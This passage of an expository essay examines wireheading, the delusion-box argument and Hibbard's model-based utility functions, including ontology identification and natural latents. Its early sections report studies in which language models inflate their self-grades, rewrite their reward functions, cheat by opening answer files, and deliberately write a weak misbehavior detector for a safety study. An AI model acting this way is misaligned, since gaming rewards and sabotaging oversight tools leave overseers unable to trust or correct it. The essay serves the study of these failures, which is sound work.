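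*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) is the closest test of the delusion-box argument. Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news stories in a sentence. In one condition, the model graded its own answer and received the grade as its reward. Llama's reward for summaries soon rose to about 0.95, while its actual score, based on overlap with a reference summary, was about 0.05. When the overlap score set the reward instead, both figures were about 0.20.

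In another condition, the model still graded itself, but the grade had no effect on its reward. It overrated its summaries by about 0.55, compared with about 0.92 when the grade affected its reward. So more than half of this inflation may have been ordinary overconfidence, and control of the reward added the rest. Cheating also did not always replace the work, since Mistral got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

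Africa and Ting also proved that tampering is the better choice under their assumptions. Their agent can always tamper successfully, so $P = 1$, and the advantage of tampering is at least $1 - r$. Ring and Orseau's bounds give the same difference when $P = 1$.

Metoyer found that agents may tamper even when it is a bad way to earn reward. He trained simple agents on grid puzzles, such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. They earned reward for solving the puzzle and also for relieving three simulated needs, and some of them had an extra action that reset all the needs to zero. If $D_t$ measures the total need at step $t$, the reward for relief at each step is $D_t - D_{t+1}$. Over a whole episode of $T$ steps, everything between the beginning and the end cancels out:

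$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - D_T \le 0.75$$

The agent can't earn more than 0.75 by resetting its needs, however often it does so. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each puzzle and found that an agent could always earn more by solving it. The best plan was to reset the needs once or twice and also solve the puzzle. But with the reset action available, agents learned to solve the door puzzle in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Most ended up behaving almost at random. When 0.1 was subtracted from their reward for each reset, agents learned to solve the puzzle in every run.

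This is a failure of learning, which the theory of ideal agents leaves out. A designer could prove that an agent gains nothing by tampering and still get an agent that tampers. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar failure. Language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, playing text versions of safety puzzles, settled on strategies that earned the visible reward before they had encountered the safe ones. Further reinforcement learning did not correct the models.

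Larger models sometimes move from small tricks to tampering with their reward. In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks, and some of the models rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such studies, notes that this happened less than 1% of the time and that the training was artificial. But neither retraining the models against the simpler tricks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the tampering.

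In November 2025 Anthropic published an experiment with more realistic training. Researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on coding environments the company used in production. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misbehavior, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. Ordinary safety training improved its behavior in conversation but not in programming. One remedy that worked was telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which kept the cheating from leading to sabotage.

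Current models commonly cheat in simpler ways. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine AI agents difficult assignments in ten categories and planted opportunities to cheat. In one task an agent had to work out where a photograph was taken, and a file elsewhere on the computer contained the coordinates. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5, wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs but opened the file in its next step. Reminders such as "Don't cheat!" often reduced cheating substantially but did not eliminate it.

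Cheating rates depend heavily on the tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates between 0% and 13.9% for 13 slightly older models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, had the highest rate. Simple changes that closed off shortcuts reduced cheating by 87.7%. More recently, Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported a finding that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

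Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated.

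Opening an answer file is very different from using a delusion box, because the agent's observations are accurate and it leaves the grader untouched. A test like CheatBench also does not reward the model as training does, so a model that cheats there might be following a habit that training happened to strengthen. Ring and Orseau's argument applies more directly to a model that works out what will earn reward and acts on it.

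Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for such models. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite messages. One copy learned that the automatic grader favors a certain coding style and that the user, for example, favors the alternative. The other copy learned the reverse. If each copy writes code in the style it believes the grader favors, then beliefs about the grader are influencing the model's behavior.

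They applied this test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run without safety training. The grader's influence tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while that of users and the company's leadership stayed comparatively flat. A late version's honesty also depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. To check the method, they tried it on gpt-oss-120b, an open model, before and after training that taught it to cheat. The average gap between the copies on one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

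The test can't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. But it is evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more like the kind of agent that Ring and Orseau described. In another test, researchers asked a late version of a model for a random odd number, and the model answered 4 after a stray block of text revealed that the grader rewarded even numbers.

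## How can utility be computed from a model the machine has yet to learn?

Hibbard illustrated his answer to the delusion box with his dogs. While he was writing *Model-based Utility Functions*, he couldn't see them, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen, and because he couldn't hear them, he believed they were resting. Their happiness was one of his motives, and he judged that they were reasonably happy using a mental model built from past observations. He therefore had a reason to avoid anything that would make the model less accurate. He could still watch a film that evening, because he would treat it as make-believe, without changing his beliefs about the dogs.

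A *model-based utility function* is one that an agent computes from the states of its world model instead of directly from its observations or rewards. Hibbard's agents have to learn that model, so the designer must write the utility function before the model exists.

### Choosing one model

Hutter's candidate programs are deterministic, so an agent needs a whole collection of them to describe a world that involves chance. Hibbard let the programs make random choices, so that one program can describe such a world, and he had the agent keep only the most probable program. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a program $q$ given the history $h$ is

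$$P(q \mid h) = \frac{P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)}{P(h)}$$

$P(h)$ is the same for every program, so the agent can ignore it and choose

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_{q}\; P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

The *likelihood* $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that the program $q$ would produce the observations in the history $h$, given the agent's actions. The prior, $\rho(q) = 2^{-|q|}$, halves with every extra bit of program length, as it does in AIXI.

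Hibbard's example is a history with the observations 1, 0 and 1. Here, 1 means that Ann smiles. One program produces a smile with probability 0.8 every evening, whatever the robot cooks, so its likelihood is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that flips a fair coin has a slightly lower likelihood, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. But if the fair-coin program is one bit shorter, its prior is twice as large. Weighting each likelihood by its relative prior then gives the fair-coin program 0.25 and the other program 0.128, so the fair-coin program is preferred.

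More evidence can reverse the result. If Ann smiles on eight evenings out of ten, the likelihoods are about 0.0067 for the 0.8 program and 0.00098 for the fair-coin program. The 0.8 program fits nearly seven times as well, so it wins unless the fair-coin program is at least three bits shorter.

Hibbard favored short programs because they state only once what many observations have in common, and so are more likely to predict new observations correctly. In his 2015 book, he compared searching for such programs to learning scientific laws.

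A robot that keeps only one program ignores the other programs' predictions. In the earlier example of two programs that disagreed about whether Ann would smile at fish, the robot gave the smile a probability of 8/9. Under Hibbard's rule, it would keep only the shorter program and treat the smile as certain. The advantage is that the designer has to look for Ann in only one model, whereas each program in Hutter's collection might represent her differently, or not at all.

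### Averaging over what the robot can't see

A world model usually has *hidden states*, facts about the world that the agent doesn't observe and has to infer. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* contains a small program with two of them. Hibbard left the states abstract, but they can represent whether Ann ate her dinner or left it, with these probabilities for each evening:

| Previous dinner | Tonight's meal | Leaves it, no smile | Leaves it, smiles | Eats it, no smile | Eats it, smiles |
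|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Soup | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Left | Cake | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Eaten | Soup | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eaten | Cake | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Ann sometimes smiles out of politeness, and she never eats soup if she ate her dinner the night before. Suppose she did not eat her last dinner, and the robot serves soup, soup and cake over the next three nights. It observes a smile, no smile and a smile.

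Two hidden histories fit these observations. Ann may have eaten the first soup, left the second and eaten the cake, which has a probability of 0.5 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.2. Or she may have smiled at the first soup without eating it, left the second and eaten the cake, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.024. The likelihood of the observations is the sum, 0.224. Dividing each probability by that sum gives a probability of about 0.89 that she ate two dinners and 0.11 that she ate one.

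The agent then averages utility over the hidden histories, $z$, weighting each one by its probability:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z) \qquad \text{where } q = \lambda(h)$$

If utility is the share of dinners that Ann eats, it is 2/3 in one hidden history and 1/3 in the other, and the average weighted by probability is about 0.63. Her smiles affect this average only as evidence of how many dinners she ate.

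The robot's actions also affect what Ann's smile indicates. If she left her previous dinner, a smile over cake means that she is eating, while a smile over soup leaves a 3 in 8 chance that she isn't. Utility therefore has to depend on the whole history of actions and observations, and Hibbard relied on this dependence in two small examples of agents that leave their delusion boxes alone.

### Learning first

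Hibbard distinguished three cases according to how much the designer knows in advance. In chess, the designer knows the environment completely and can program both the model and the utility function from the start. In the physical world, the designer knows some of what exists, such as people, businesses and crops, but the world is too complex and changeable to program in full. The designer therefore has to write the utility function in terms of descriptions, which the agent matches to parts of its model after learning it. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, a model-based utility function is impossible.

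Reinforcement learning needs only a reward, but Hibbard argued that a reward that accurately reflects what the agent should be doing is itself significant knowledge about the environment. A designer who knew nothing about the environment could not supply one, so reinforcement learning has no clear advantage in that last case.

The agent can't match descriptions until it has a model, so it starts with a *training utility function* that motivates it to learn. At time step $M$ it switches to its model-based *mature* utility function. A designer with experience of similar environments might choose $M$ in advance, or the agent might switch when its predictions become accurate enough. In many settings the agent should keep learning after that, perhaps by alternating between the two functions, and its descriptions may then match different things.

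The 2015 book suggests the utility function of Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent as one possible training function. But that agent might serve Ann spoiled fish to see what happens, and the 2012 paper places no limits on what the agent may do while learning. Hibbard's two-stage architecture, which he also published in 2012, assigns the learning to an agent that doesn't act.

### What a computer could work out

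Hutter proved that no computer can run AIXI exactly. Hibbard wanted a utility function that a computer could calculate in finite time, so he restricted the models to programs with a fixed amount of memory. In support, he cited the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that the observable universe can hold no more than about 10<sup>120</sup> bits of information.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proved that the agent can compute its utility if it can find a model and if the procedure for matching descriptions always stops, even when it finds no match. He then knew of no algorithm for finding the best model, and suggested settling for a good one.

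He later found such an algorithm, and his 2015 book gives a short proof. A program that lists the observations in order always fits the history perfectly, so its likelihood is 1. If it is $n$ bits long, its score is $2^{-n}$. Any longer program has a smaller prior and a likelihood of at most 1, so its score is lower. The agent therefore only has to check the finitely many programs of up to $n$ bits.

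If the list takes 20 bits, the agent has at most about two million programs to check. At 100 bits, the limit is about 2.5 × 10<sup>30</sup>, and a single photograph takes far more than 100 bits. Hibbard accepted that the search is impractical but valued it as a theoretical result. A real agent would have to use approximate methods for learning models, so its utility function would be approximate too.

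### Finding John Smith

Hibbard's example of a utility function for the real world is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". If the agent's model gives John Smith a 90% chance of being healthy, the utility is 0.9. But first the agent has to find the parts of the model that represent John Smith and his health.

The designer could describe him with a name and address, a physical description, photographs and recordings. Hibbard did not explain how the agent would match these to the model. He assumed that the utility function would include algorithms for doing so, and cited textbooks on recognizing people and objects.

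Those textbooks are mostly about classifying data such as images, which is a different task. An agent could run a face recognizer on the images that its model predicts its camera will record, but its utility would then depend on observations again, and a photograph of a healthy John Smith would score 1. The agent has to find whatever in the model *causes* the images of John Smith, but the hidden states in a learned program are unlabeled.

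Hibbard recognized that the search might fail because the model might contain nothing that fits the description, or several things that do. The agent would then either fail or keep learning to try to find a match. He expected designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions with the flexibility needed to work.

A wrong match is more dangerous than no match, which the designers would probably notice. Suppose the model has one variable for John Smith's health and another for what his doctor writes in his medical records. The two agree in nearly every example the designer could give. If the agent chooses the records, it will do well until it can alter them, so the smiley-face problem recurs inside the model.

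### Ontological crises

A few months before Hibbard submitted his paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) described what happens when an agent's goal refers to something its model no longer contains. An *ontology* here means the set of things and states a model uses to describe the world. De Blanc's example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces its model with one based on quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental or even clearly defined, its utility function may no longer refer to anything.

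De Blanc proposed translating the goal. Let $U_0$ be the utility function for the states of the old model, and let $\phi(s' \mid s)$ be the probability that state $s$ in the new model corresponds to state $s'$ in the old one. The new utility function is then

$$U_1(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U_0(s')$$

To find $\phi$, he looked for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that preserve predictions as well as possible. If the agent translates a state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates that result back, it should nearly match the new model's prediction.

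He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. In the best result from ten runs of the search, each end of the new corridor corresponded to the same end of the old one, so the agent still went to the right-hand end. The new middle cell corresponded about equally to the two middle cells of the old corridor. If the agent's goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, it would now give that cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5.

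De Blanc called his method ad hoc and wrote that it is not practical for large models. The method also works better for the ends of the corridor than for the cells in between, because the agent can see when it has reached an end but can't tell the other cells apart by looking. John Smith's health is more like those other cells.

De Blanc's proposal also differs from Hibbard's in starting with a model that the programmers had written and understood. De Blanc warned that they might not understand a model that the agent had learned. Hibbard's designer has only a description and no old model to translate from.

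*Ontology identification*, an encyclopedia article on AI alignment, illustrates the problem using an agent whose goal seems much simpler than health. The agent must make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. A program that perfectly predicts the agent's camera images may contain a detailed model of the world, but there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in that model.

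In one thought experiment from the article, the designers avoid this difficulty by allowing only models made of classical atoms, so the utility function can count the carbon atoms directly. The agent then observes quantum effects. Its simplest available explanation is that a giant computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling its camera. The agent would try to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary world that contains this computer, and would ignore the diamonds its designers meant.

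An agent can have this problem without discovering new physics, if it finds a more efficient way to represent what it already knows. Hibbard's rule for choosing models encourages this, because under it the agent always chooses the shorter of two programs that make the same predictions. He noted in his book that the agent will therefore never choose the true program if a shorter one predicts exactly the same observations. He was discussing how to learn accurate models, but the point also matters for John Smith. If a program can predict every observation without representing him separately, and is shorter as a result, the agent will choose it.

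### Restricting the model, or asking questions

Designers could allow only models that they know how to search. The encyclopedia article suggests *dynamic Bayesian networks*, which describe the world as a set of variables and specify how each one depends on the others from one moment to the next. These networks show what causes what, so a utility function could refer to "the cause of a picture of a diamond". Hibbard used them in his 2012 examples, but by 2015 he preferred ordinary programs with limited memory because they can express general laws more compactly. Compactness may help the agent predict, but it makes John Smith harder to find in the model. Even a network might simulate some other program, with the diamonds represented inside that program.

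The agent could also repeat the matching whenever its model changes, and consult its programmers when it is unsure. It would then have to find its programmers in the new model. Some of its questions would be about values. An agent that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, and one that starts representing John Smith's health as several hundred measurements has to decide which matter and how much.

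In his 2015 book, Hibbard avoids part of the problem by having the agent question its model of a person in ordinary language, through the same channels it uses to talk to the real person. The designers don't have to understand how the model produces its answers, but they must rely on its predictions of what people would say. To show how badly a model can go wrong, Hibbard gave the example of an agent whose model represents a pistol on the table as a hair dryer, and who may shoot itself in the head while trying to dry its hair.

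*Eliciting latent knowledge* proposes questioning the AI itself. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault by predicting what a camera will show after each possible series of actions. The AI might choose actions that look good on camera but are actually bad, so the owner would like to ask it what it knows about the diamond.

To train an AI to answer such questions, people would have to supply examples with correct answers. *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a puzzle. Suppose an AI learns to translate human concepts correctly in general from examples that contain only objective questions, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. If translating those concepts requires an understanding of human values, it is unclear where the AI got the information about values. A comment in the discussion adds that a preference for simple translations could rule out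 the honest one, which may be complicated when the model is very large.

### When two minds must share a concept

A more hopeful reply is that some concepts are so useful that any good model will contain them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved a version of this. They considered two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may use different hidden variables. Each agent's variable must account for everything the two parts have in common, so that once the agent knows its value, neither part gives further information about the other.

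Alice's variable is a *natural latent* if she could also work it out from either part alone. Temperature is an example. Any sizable portion of a gas at equilibrium is enough to determine its temperature, and anyone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about one portion by examining another far away. Wentworth and Lorell proved that Bob's variable is guaranteed to determine Alice's if hers is natural, but not otherwise. A natural latent is determined because Bob's variable contains everything the two parts have in common, which includes any variable that Alice can work out from either part.

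The result also holds approximately. Suppose somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The same side usually comes up more often in both batches, but not always, because the coin may be nearly fair. Wentworth and Lorell calculated that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side comes up more often, compared with 1 bit for a complete guess.

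Hibbard's models meet one of these conditions automatically. For any fixed plan of action, the model's current state accounts for everything that past and future observations have in common. So if the model predicts correctly, its state must determine any fact that someone could infer from past observations alone and also from future observations alone. Whether John Smith lives at a certain address may be such a fact, but whether he is healthy may not be, because a tumor that will make him ill next year may not yet have affected anything the agent has observed.

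The theorem also shows only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell wrote that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which variables.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, applies to models with many concepts. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* illustrates it with 36 points in four clusters, arranged in two pairs. One model of the points has a separate variable for the center of each cluster and of each pair. Another feeds one long list of random numbers into a neural network that produces all the points at once. Eisenstat's measure gives the model with separate variables a much better score, because a few points are enough to estimate the variables that affect them. He proved that two models with perfect scores share their concepts, in the sense that each concept in one, together with the broader concepts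 above it, determines its counterpart in the other.

A model could predict well and still be badly organized by this measure. Hibbard's rule depends only on how well a program fits and how short it is. Short programs may tend to be well organized, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Looking inside trained models

Researchers have recently checked whether models trained to predict contain the concepts that humans would expect. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the orbits of planets. It predicted the planets' paths accurately, but when the researchers tested whether it had learned about gravity, the forces it predicted followed a nonsensical law. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tried to explain this failure, which had occurred even with 20 billion tokens of training data. A designer who had written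 a utility function about gravitational force would have found nothing suitable in the 2025 model.

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three leading systems that learn a world model and use it for control, on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. The two systems trained for a particular task could earn high rewards even when their models' predictions went wrong within a few steps. In most conditions, the researchers could recover positions from the models' internal states with errors of 0 to 7%, relative to a baseline that guesses without using the state. Velocity errors were 3 to 22%, and were larger when the models had learned from images, because a single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving.

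They described their results as counterexamples, not as evidence that all world models fail in this way. But the results undermine the idea that an agent's success shows its model is accurate and therefore ready for a mature utility function. Hibbard's suggestion to wait until the agent's predictions are accurate is a better test, but the orbit model would still have passed it.

To recover positions and velocities, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained *probes*, small networks that learn to read a given quantity from a model's internal state. A probe is a practical version of the matching algorithm that Hibbard assumed. Training a probe requires examples with correct answers. The researchers got these from a simulator, but nobody has a simulator that records whether John Smith is healthy.

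Such outside information seems unavoidable. According to *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), several translations between two sets of concepts can work equally well, including ones that reverse the meanings. In its example, a model's "Latin" concepts for one and zero mean the opposite of their English counterparts, yet every calculation is still correct. A model could reverse "healthy" and "ill" in the same way, and only a further check on what the concepts refer to would reveal it.

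*Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) contains a similar theorem. Under certain assumptions, a model that has learned to predict perfectly must contain the true state of the world, but possibly in unfamiliar coordinates. After an additional training step that aligns part of the model with known physical quantities, that part differs from the true quantities only by an affine map, such as the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, though the map may also mix several quantities together.

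Language models offer a new source of information about what words mean. *GRAIL* (2026) describes an agent that learns concepts such as "left" and "right" while it learns a task, and sometimes confuses them. The researchers obtained general definitions from a language model and penalized the agent when its concepts departed from those definitions. *Disentangling Concept Semantics via Multilingual Averaging in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looks for concepts inside a language model by matching the categories of a formal ontology to the model's internal states.

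Language models, which Hibbard did not have in 2012, make his assumption about matching algorithms more plausible, because they can produce a much better explanation of "healthy" than any description he could have written. But although people can easily check whether an agent has confused left with right, they will find it much harder to check what it has taken "healthy" to mean, especially if it comes to know more about John Smith's body than his doctors do.

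## Does such an agent really refuse to deceive itself?

Hibbard answered this question with two small worked examples in which an agent with a model-based utility function can overwrite what it sees but does better if it doesn't. The arithmetic, which is easy to check because every variable is either 0 or 1, contains two slips. Neither changes his conclusion, but working through the numbers shows that his reason for it is less general than he thought.

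### The cycling world

Imagine a light that is on (1) or off (0) at each step. Let $s$ be its present state, $r$ its state one step ago and $v$ its state two steps ago. The light is normally on if its states two and three steps earlier differ, and off if they are the same. This produces the pattern 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, which then repeats. But at each step there is a 1% chance that the light does the opposite, and the world carries on from there. In symbols, where "xor" gives 1 if its two inputs differ:

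$$s_t = r_{t-1} \text{ xor } v_{t-1} \;\text{ (reversed with probability 0.01)} \qquad r_t = s_{t-1} \qquad v_t = r_{t-1}$$

The agent sees $s$ and $v$ but not $r$. It also has a switch, a simple version of the delusion box, that replaces both observations with values it chooses. At each step it makes a guess, which has no effect on the light. Its utility is 1 if the guess matches $r$ and 0 otherwise.

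The agent first has to learn that a light lies behind its observations. Two on-off variables have only four combinations, too few to track a seven-step cycle, so its model needs a third variable. If the agent overwrites its observations for a few steps and then stops, the pattern usually resumes at the step it would have reached anyway, so something other than the observations must store the position in the cycle. Hibbard also wrote a program that tried 1,458 combinations of equally simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle.

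Now suppose the model gives a probability $p$ that the hidden variable is 1. Guessing 1 has an expected utility of $p$ and guessing 0 has $1-p$, so the agent can expect the larger of the two. This is 0.5 if it considers both values equally likely and 1 if it is certain. Overwriting its observations would make it less certain, so it leaves the switch alone.

The hidden variable is simply what the light showed one step earlier. An agent that watches has just seen it, and always guesses right. In his 2015 book, Hibbard puts the accuracy of honest observation at 0.99, but by his own equations it is 1. (It would be 0.99 if the agent had to guess what the light will do next.)

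If the agent starts overwriting, its first guess is still certain to be right, because it saw the light just before. After that it has to work out the answer from the rule, and a disruption it didn't see can make the answer wrong. A second one can make it right again. If $k$ unseen steps could each have contained a disruption that matters, the guess is right when an even number of them did:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1 + 0.98^k}{2}$$

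| Step of overwriting | Unseen steps that matter ($k$) | Chance of guessing right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.980 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.971 |
| 50 | 28 | 0.78 |
| 99 | 56 | 0.66 |

The chance tends to 0.5, the same as a coin toss. The agent loses 0.01 on its next guess after even one step of overwriting, so in this world it does best to watch all the time.

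### The coin-toss world

In the other example, the agent can see the variable that matters but has to predict it. Every four steps, the world tosses a coin to decide whether the light is on or off, and between tosses the light doesn't change. The agent's utility is 1 if its action at the previous step matches the light now. Hibbard reasoned that it can predict the light perfectly on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other:

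$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.875$$

If it keeps overwriting its observations, it knows nothing about the light after the next toss, and its average utility falls to 0.5.

The figure of 0.875 depends on the agent seeing the light at each step before it acts. In Hibbard's framework, the agent acts first and observes afterwards, so its latest observation is two steps older than the light it has to match. Half the time, a toss comes between that observation and the light, so the average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is still better than 0.5.

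A more serious problem is that the agent doesn't need to keep watching. The tosses come at regular intervals, which its model can track, so it only needs to observe the result of each toss. It could overwrite the other three observations in every four and lose nothing. The example therefore shows only that the agent won't blind itself permanently.

### Is it the need for information that keeps the agent honest?

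Hibbard took the examples to illustrate that an agent must keep observing its world, because maximizing its utility requires estimating the world's state as accurately as possible. He admitted that this does not hold in a deterministic world, where an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything without observing it. Without the 1% disruptions, the agent in the cycling world could overwrite its observations forever and still guess right every time. But Hibbard wrote in his book that our universe is "fundamentally stochastic", so no agent could predict it perfectly.

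But randomness doesn't guarantee that information is useful. Suppose the kitchen robot's utility is the share of dinners that Ann eats, and the probabilities are those in the earlier table. If Ann left her last dinner, she eats cake with probability 0.7 and soup with probability 0.5. If she ate it, she eats cake with probability 0.4 and never eats soup. Cake is the better choice in both cases, even when the robot plans ahead. The robot will therefore serve cake every evening, whatever its camera shows, so its observations don't increase its expected utility even though its world is random and its utility function is model-based.

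A sharper estimate doesn't by itself raise expected utility. The agent that gives John Smith a 90% chance of being healthy has a utility of 0.9. A perfect medical test would change this to 1 with probability 0.9 and to 0 with probability 0.1, which still averages 0.9. The test helps only if the agent would do something different after a bad result. Hibbard's agents can nearly always use new information because their utility depends on a guess.

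A better reason to expect honesty is that putting a photograph over the camera doesn't raise a model-based utility. This holds in a deterministic world too. But it only removes the robot's incentive to deceive itself and doesn't give it a reason to stay informed. The cake-serving robot would cover its camera if doing so saved a little electricity and its utility function gave electricity any weight.

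### Valuing information and caring about the world

In both examples, the agent has no influence over the light. Suppose the agent in the coin-toss world also had a lever that stopped the tosses. Pulling it would raise the agent's average utility from 0.875 to 1, and afterwards the agent would have no reason to look at the light again. The agent values information while the world is uncertain, but it would prefer a world with nothing to find out. It would therefore make the world itself easier to predict, much as Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker does with its observations.

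A model-based utility function can reward accurate guesses about the world or particular outcomes in it, depending on how the designer writes it. One that counts Ann's dinners gives the robot a reason to feed her, but one that scores the robot's guesses about whether she ate would still give it a high score if she never ate again, because it could always guess no and be right. Hibbard's examples test only functions that score guesses.

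Hibbard had a better reason in mind. In a 2013 note, he explained that he avoids becoming a methamphetamine addict because his model of the world predicts that he would stop valuing his health and his wife, and he cares about both now. His book has a drawing of a man with a syringe who thinks ahead in the same way, and Hibbard wrote that similar logic applies to agents with model-based utility functions. But the man refuses the drug because it would damage what he cares about, while the agents in the examples leave the box alone because it would make their guesses worse. The man's reason would hold even if he could predict the rest of his life perfectly.

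### Why Ring and Orseau were also right

Ring and Orseau argued that most of their agents would use the delusion box, and Hibbard did not dispute this. He pointed out that their utility functions are defined only from observations, whereas his also depends on what the agent has done. A function of the camera images alone has to give a real smile and a photographed one the same score, but one that also includes the robot's actions can score them differently because it takes into account that the robot taped up the photograph.

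Ring and Orseau's framework allows utility functions of this kind, since it defines utility over whole histories, but they didn't examine one based on the state of the world inferred from observations. A world model alone doesn't prevent self-deception. Their prediction-seeker has one but still uses the box, because its utility depends on what it observes.

Writing a model-based function is not enough either, because the agent might match the function's description to the wrong thing. In the coin-toss world, the description is "the environment variable that is observed", which Hibbard meant to match the light. If the agent matched it to its own observation instead, it could use the box to overwrite each observation with its previous guess. It would choose to do so, because its utility would then be 1 at every step, compared with the 0.875 it could get without the box.

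### Learning from corrupted observations

Hibbard's agents also learn their models while their sensors are unobstructed. Suppose instead that somebody taped a photograph of a smiling Ann over the robot's camera before switching the robot on. One program models Ann as always in front of the camera and smiling. Another models a photograph over the camera, with Ann somewhere behind it. Both predict the same images, so their likelihoods are equal. If the first program is ten bits shorter, its prior is 1,024 times as large, and Hibbard's rule selects it. Unless the robot happens to knock the photograph off, it will keep believing that Ann is happy, and its utility function will give it no reason to check.

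The agent could also corrupt its own training. If its training utility function rewarded accurate prediction, it could cover its camera with something predictable, as the prediction-seeker does, and learn a model of that instead of the world. The model would pass Hibbard's readiness test because its predictions would be almost perfect. Training the agent to seek knowledge, as he later suggested, would be safer.

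### A general argument, and a learned utility function

Hibbard himself listed it as a limitation that he had only given examples. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, supplied a simple general version of his argument. They divided the state of the world into two parts: what the agent has done to its senses, $d$, and everything else, $x$. If utility depends only on $x$, then the value of an action $a$ is

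$$V(a) = \sum_{x,d} P(x, d \mid a)\, u(x) = \sum_{x} P(x \mid a)\, u(x)$$

The delusion $d$ drops out, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. This argument doesn't depend on randomness or on a need for information, and it covers every utility function of this form, but only for an agent that takes a single action. Everitt and Hutter add that Hibbard told them privately his functions differ in spirit from theirs, but a similar argument seemed to them to apply to both.

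They also found that a utility function can depend on the state of the world and still reward self-delusion, because the agent's sensors are part of the world. "The smile scorer reads 1" is a fact about the kitchen, just like "Ann has eaten her dinner". To rule out such functions, the designer has to know which parts of the model represent the sensors. That may be very hard if the model is a neural network whose internal states nobody can interpret.

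Everitt and Hutter's own proposal, *value reinforcement learning*, is a version of Dewey's value learning in which the agent treats the reward it receives as evidence about the right utility function. They proved that without a further safeguard, such an agent behaves exactly like an ordinary reinforcement learner.

They illustrated the problem with a chess-playing agent that can either reach a neutral position or lose. It is considering two utility functions, both of which give the neutral position 0. The one it thinks more likely, with probability 2/3, gives losing −1, and the other gives losing +1. If the agent loses on purpose and sets its reward sensor to read 1, only the less likely function fits the evidence. The agent will then be certain that losing has a value of 1, so it chooses to lose and set the sensor.

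The safeguard is to forbid any action after which the agent's predictions of its reward would differ from what its candidate utility functions predict. After tampering with the sensor, the agent expects a reward of 1 with certainty, but its candidates give that reward a probability of only 1/3 for losing. The action is therefore forbidden. For the actions that remain, the value works out as

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} P(s \mid a)\, P(u)\, u(s)$$

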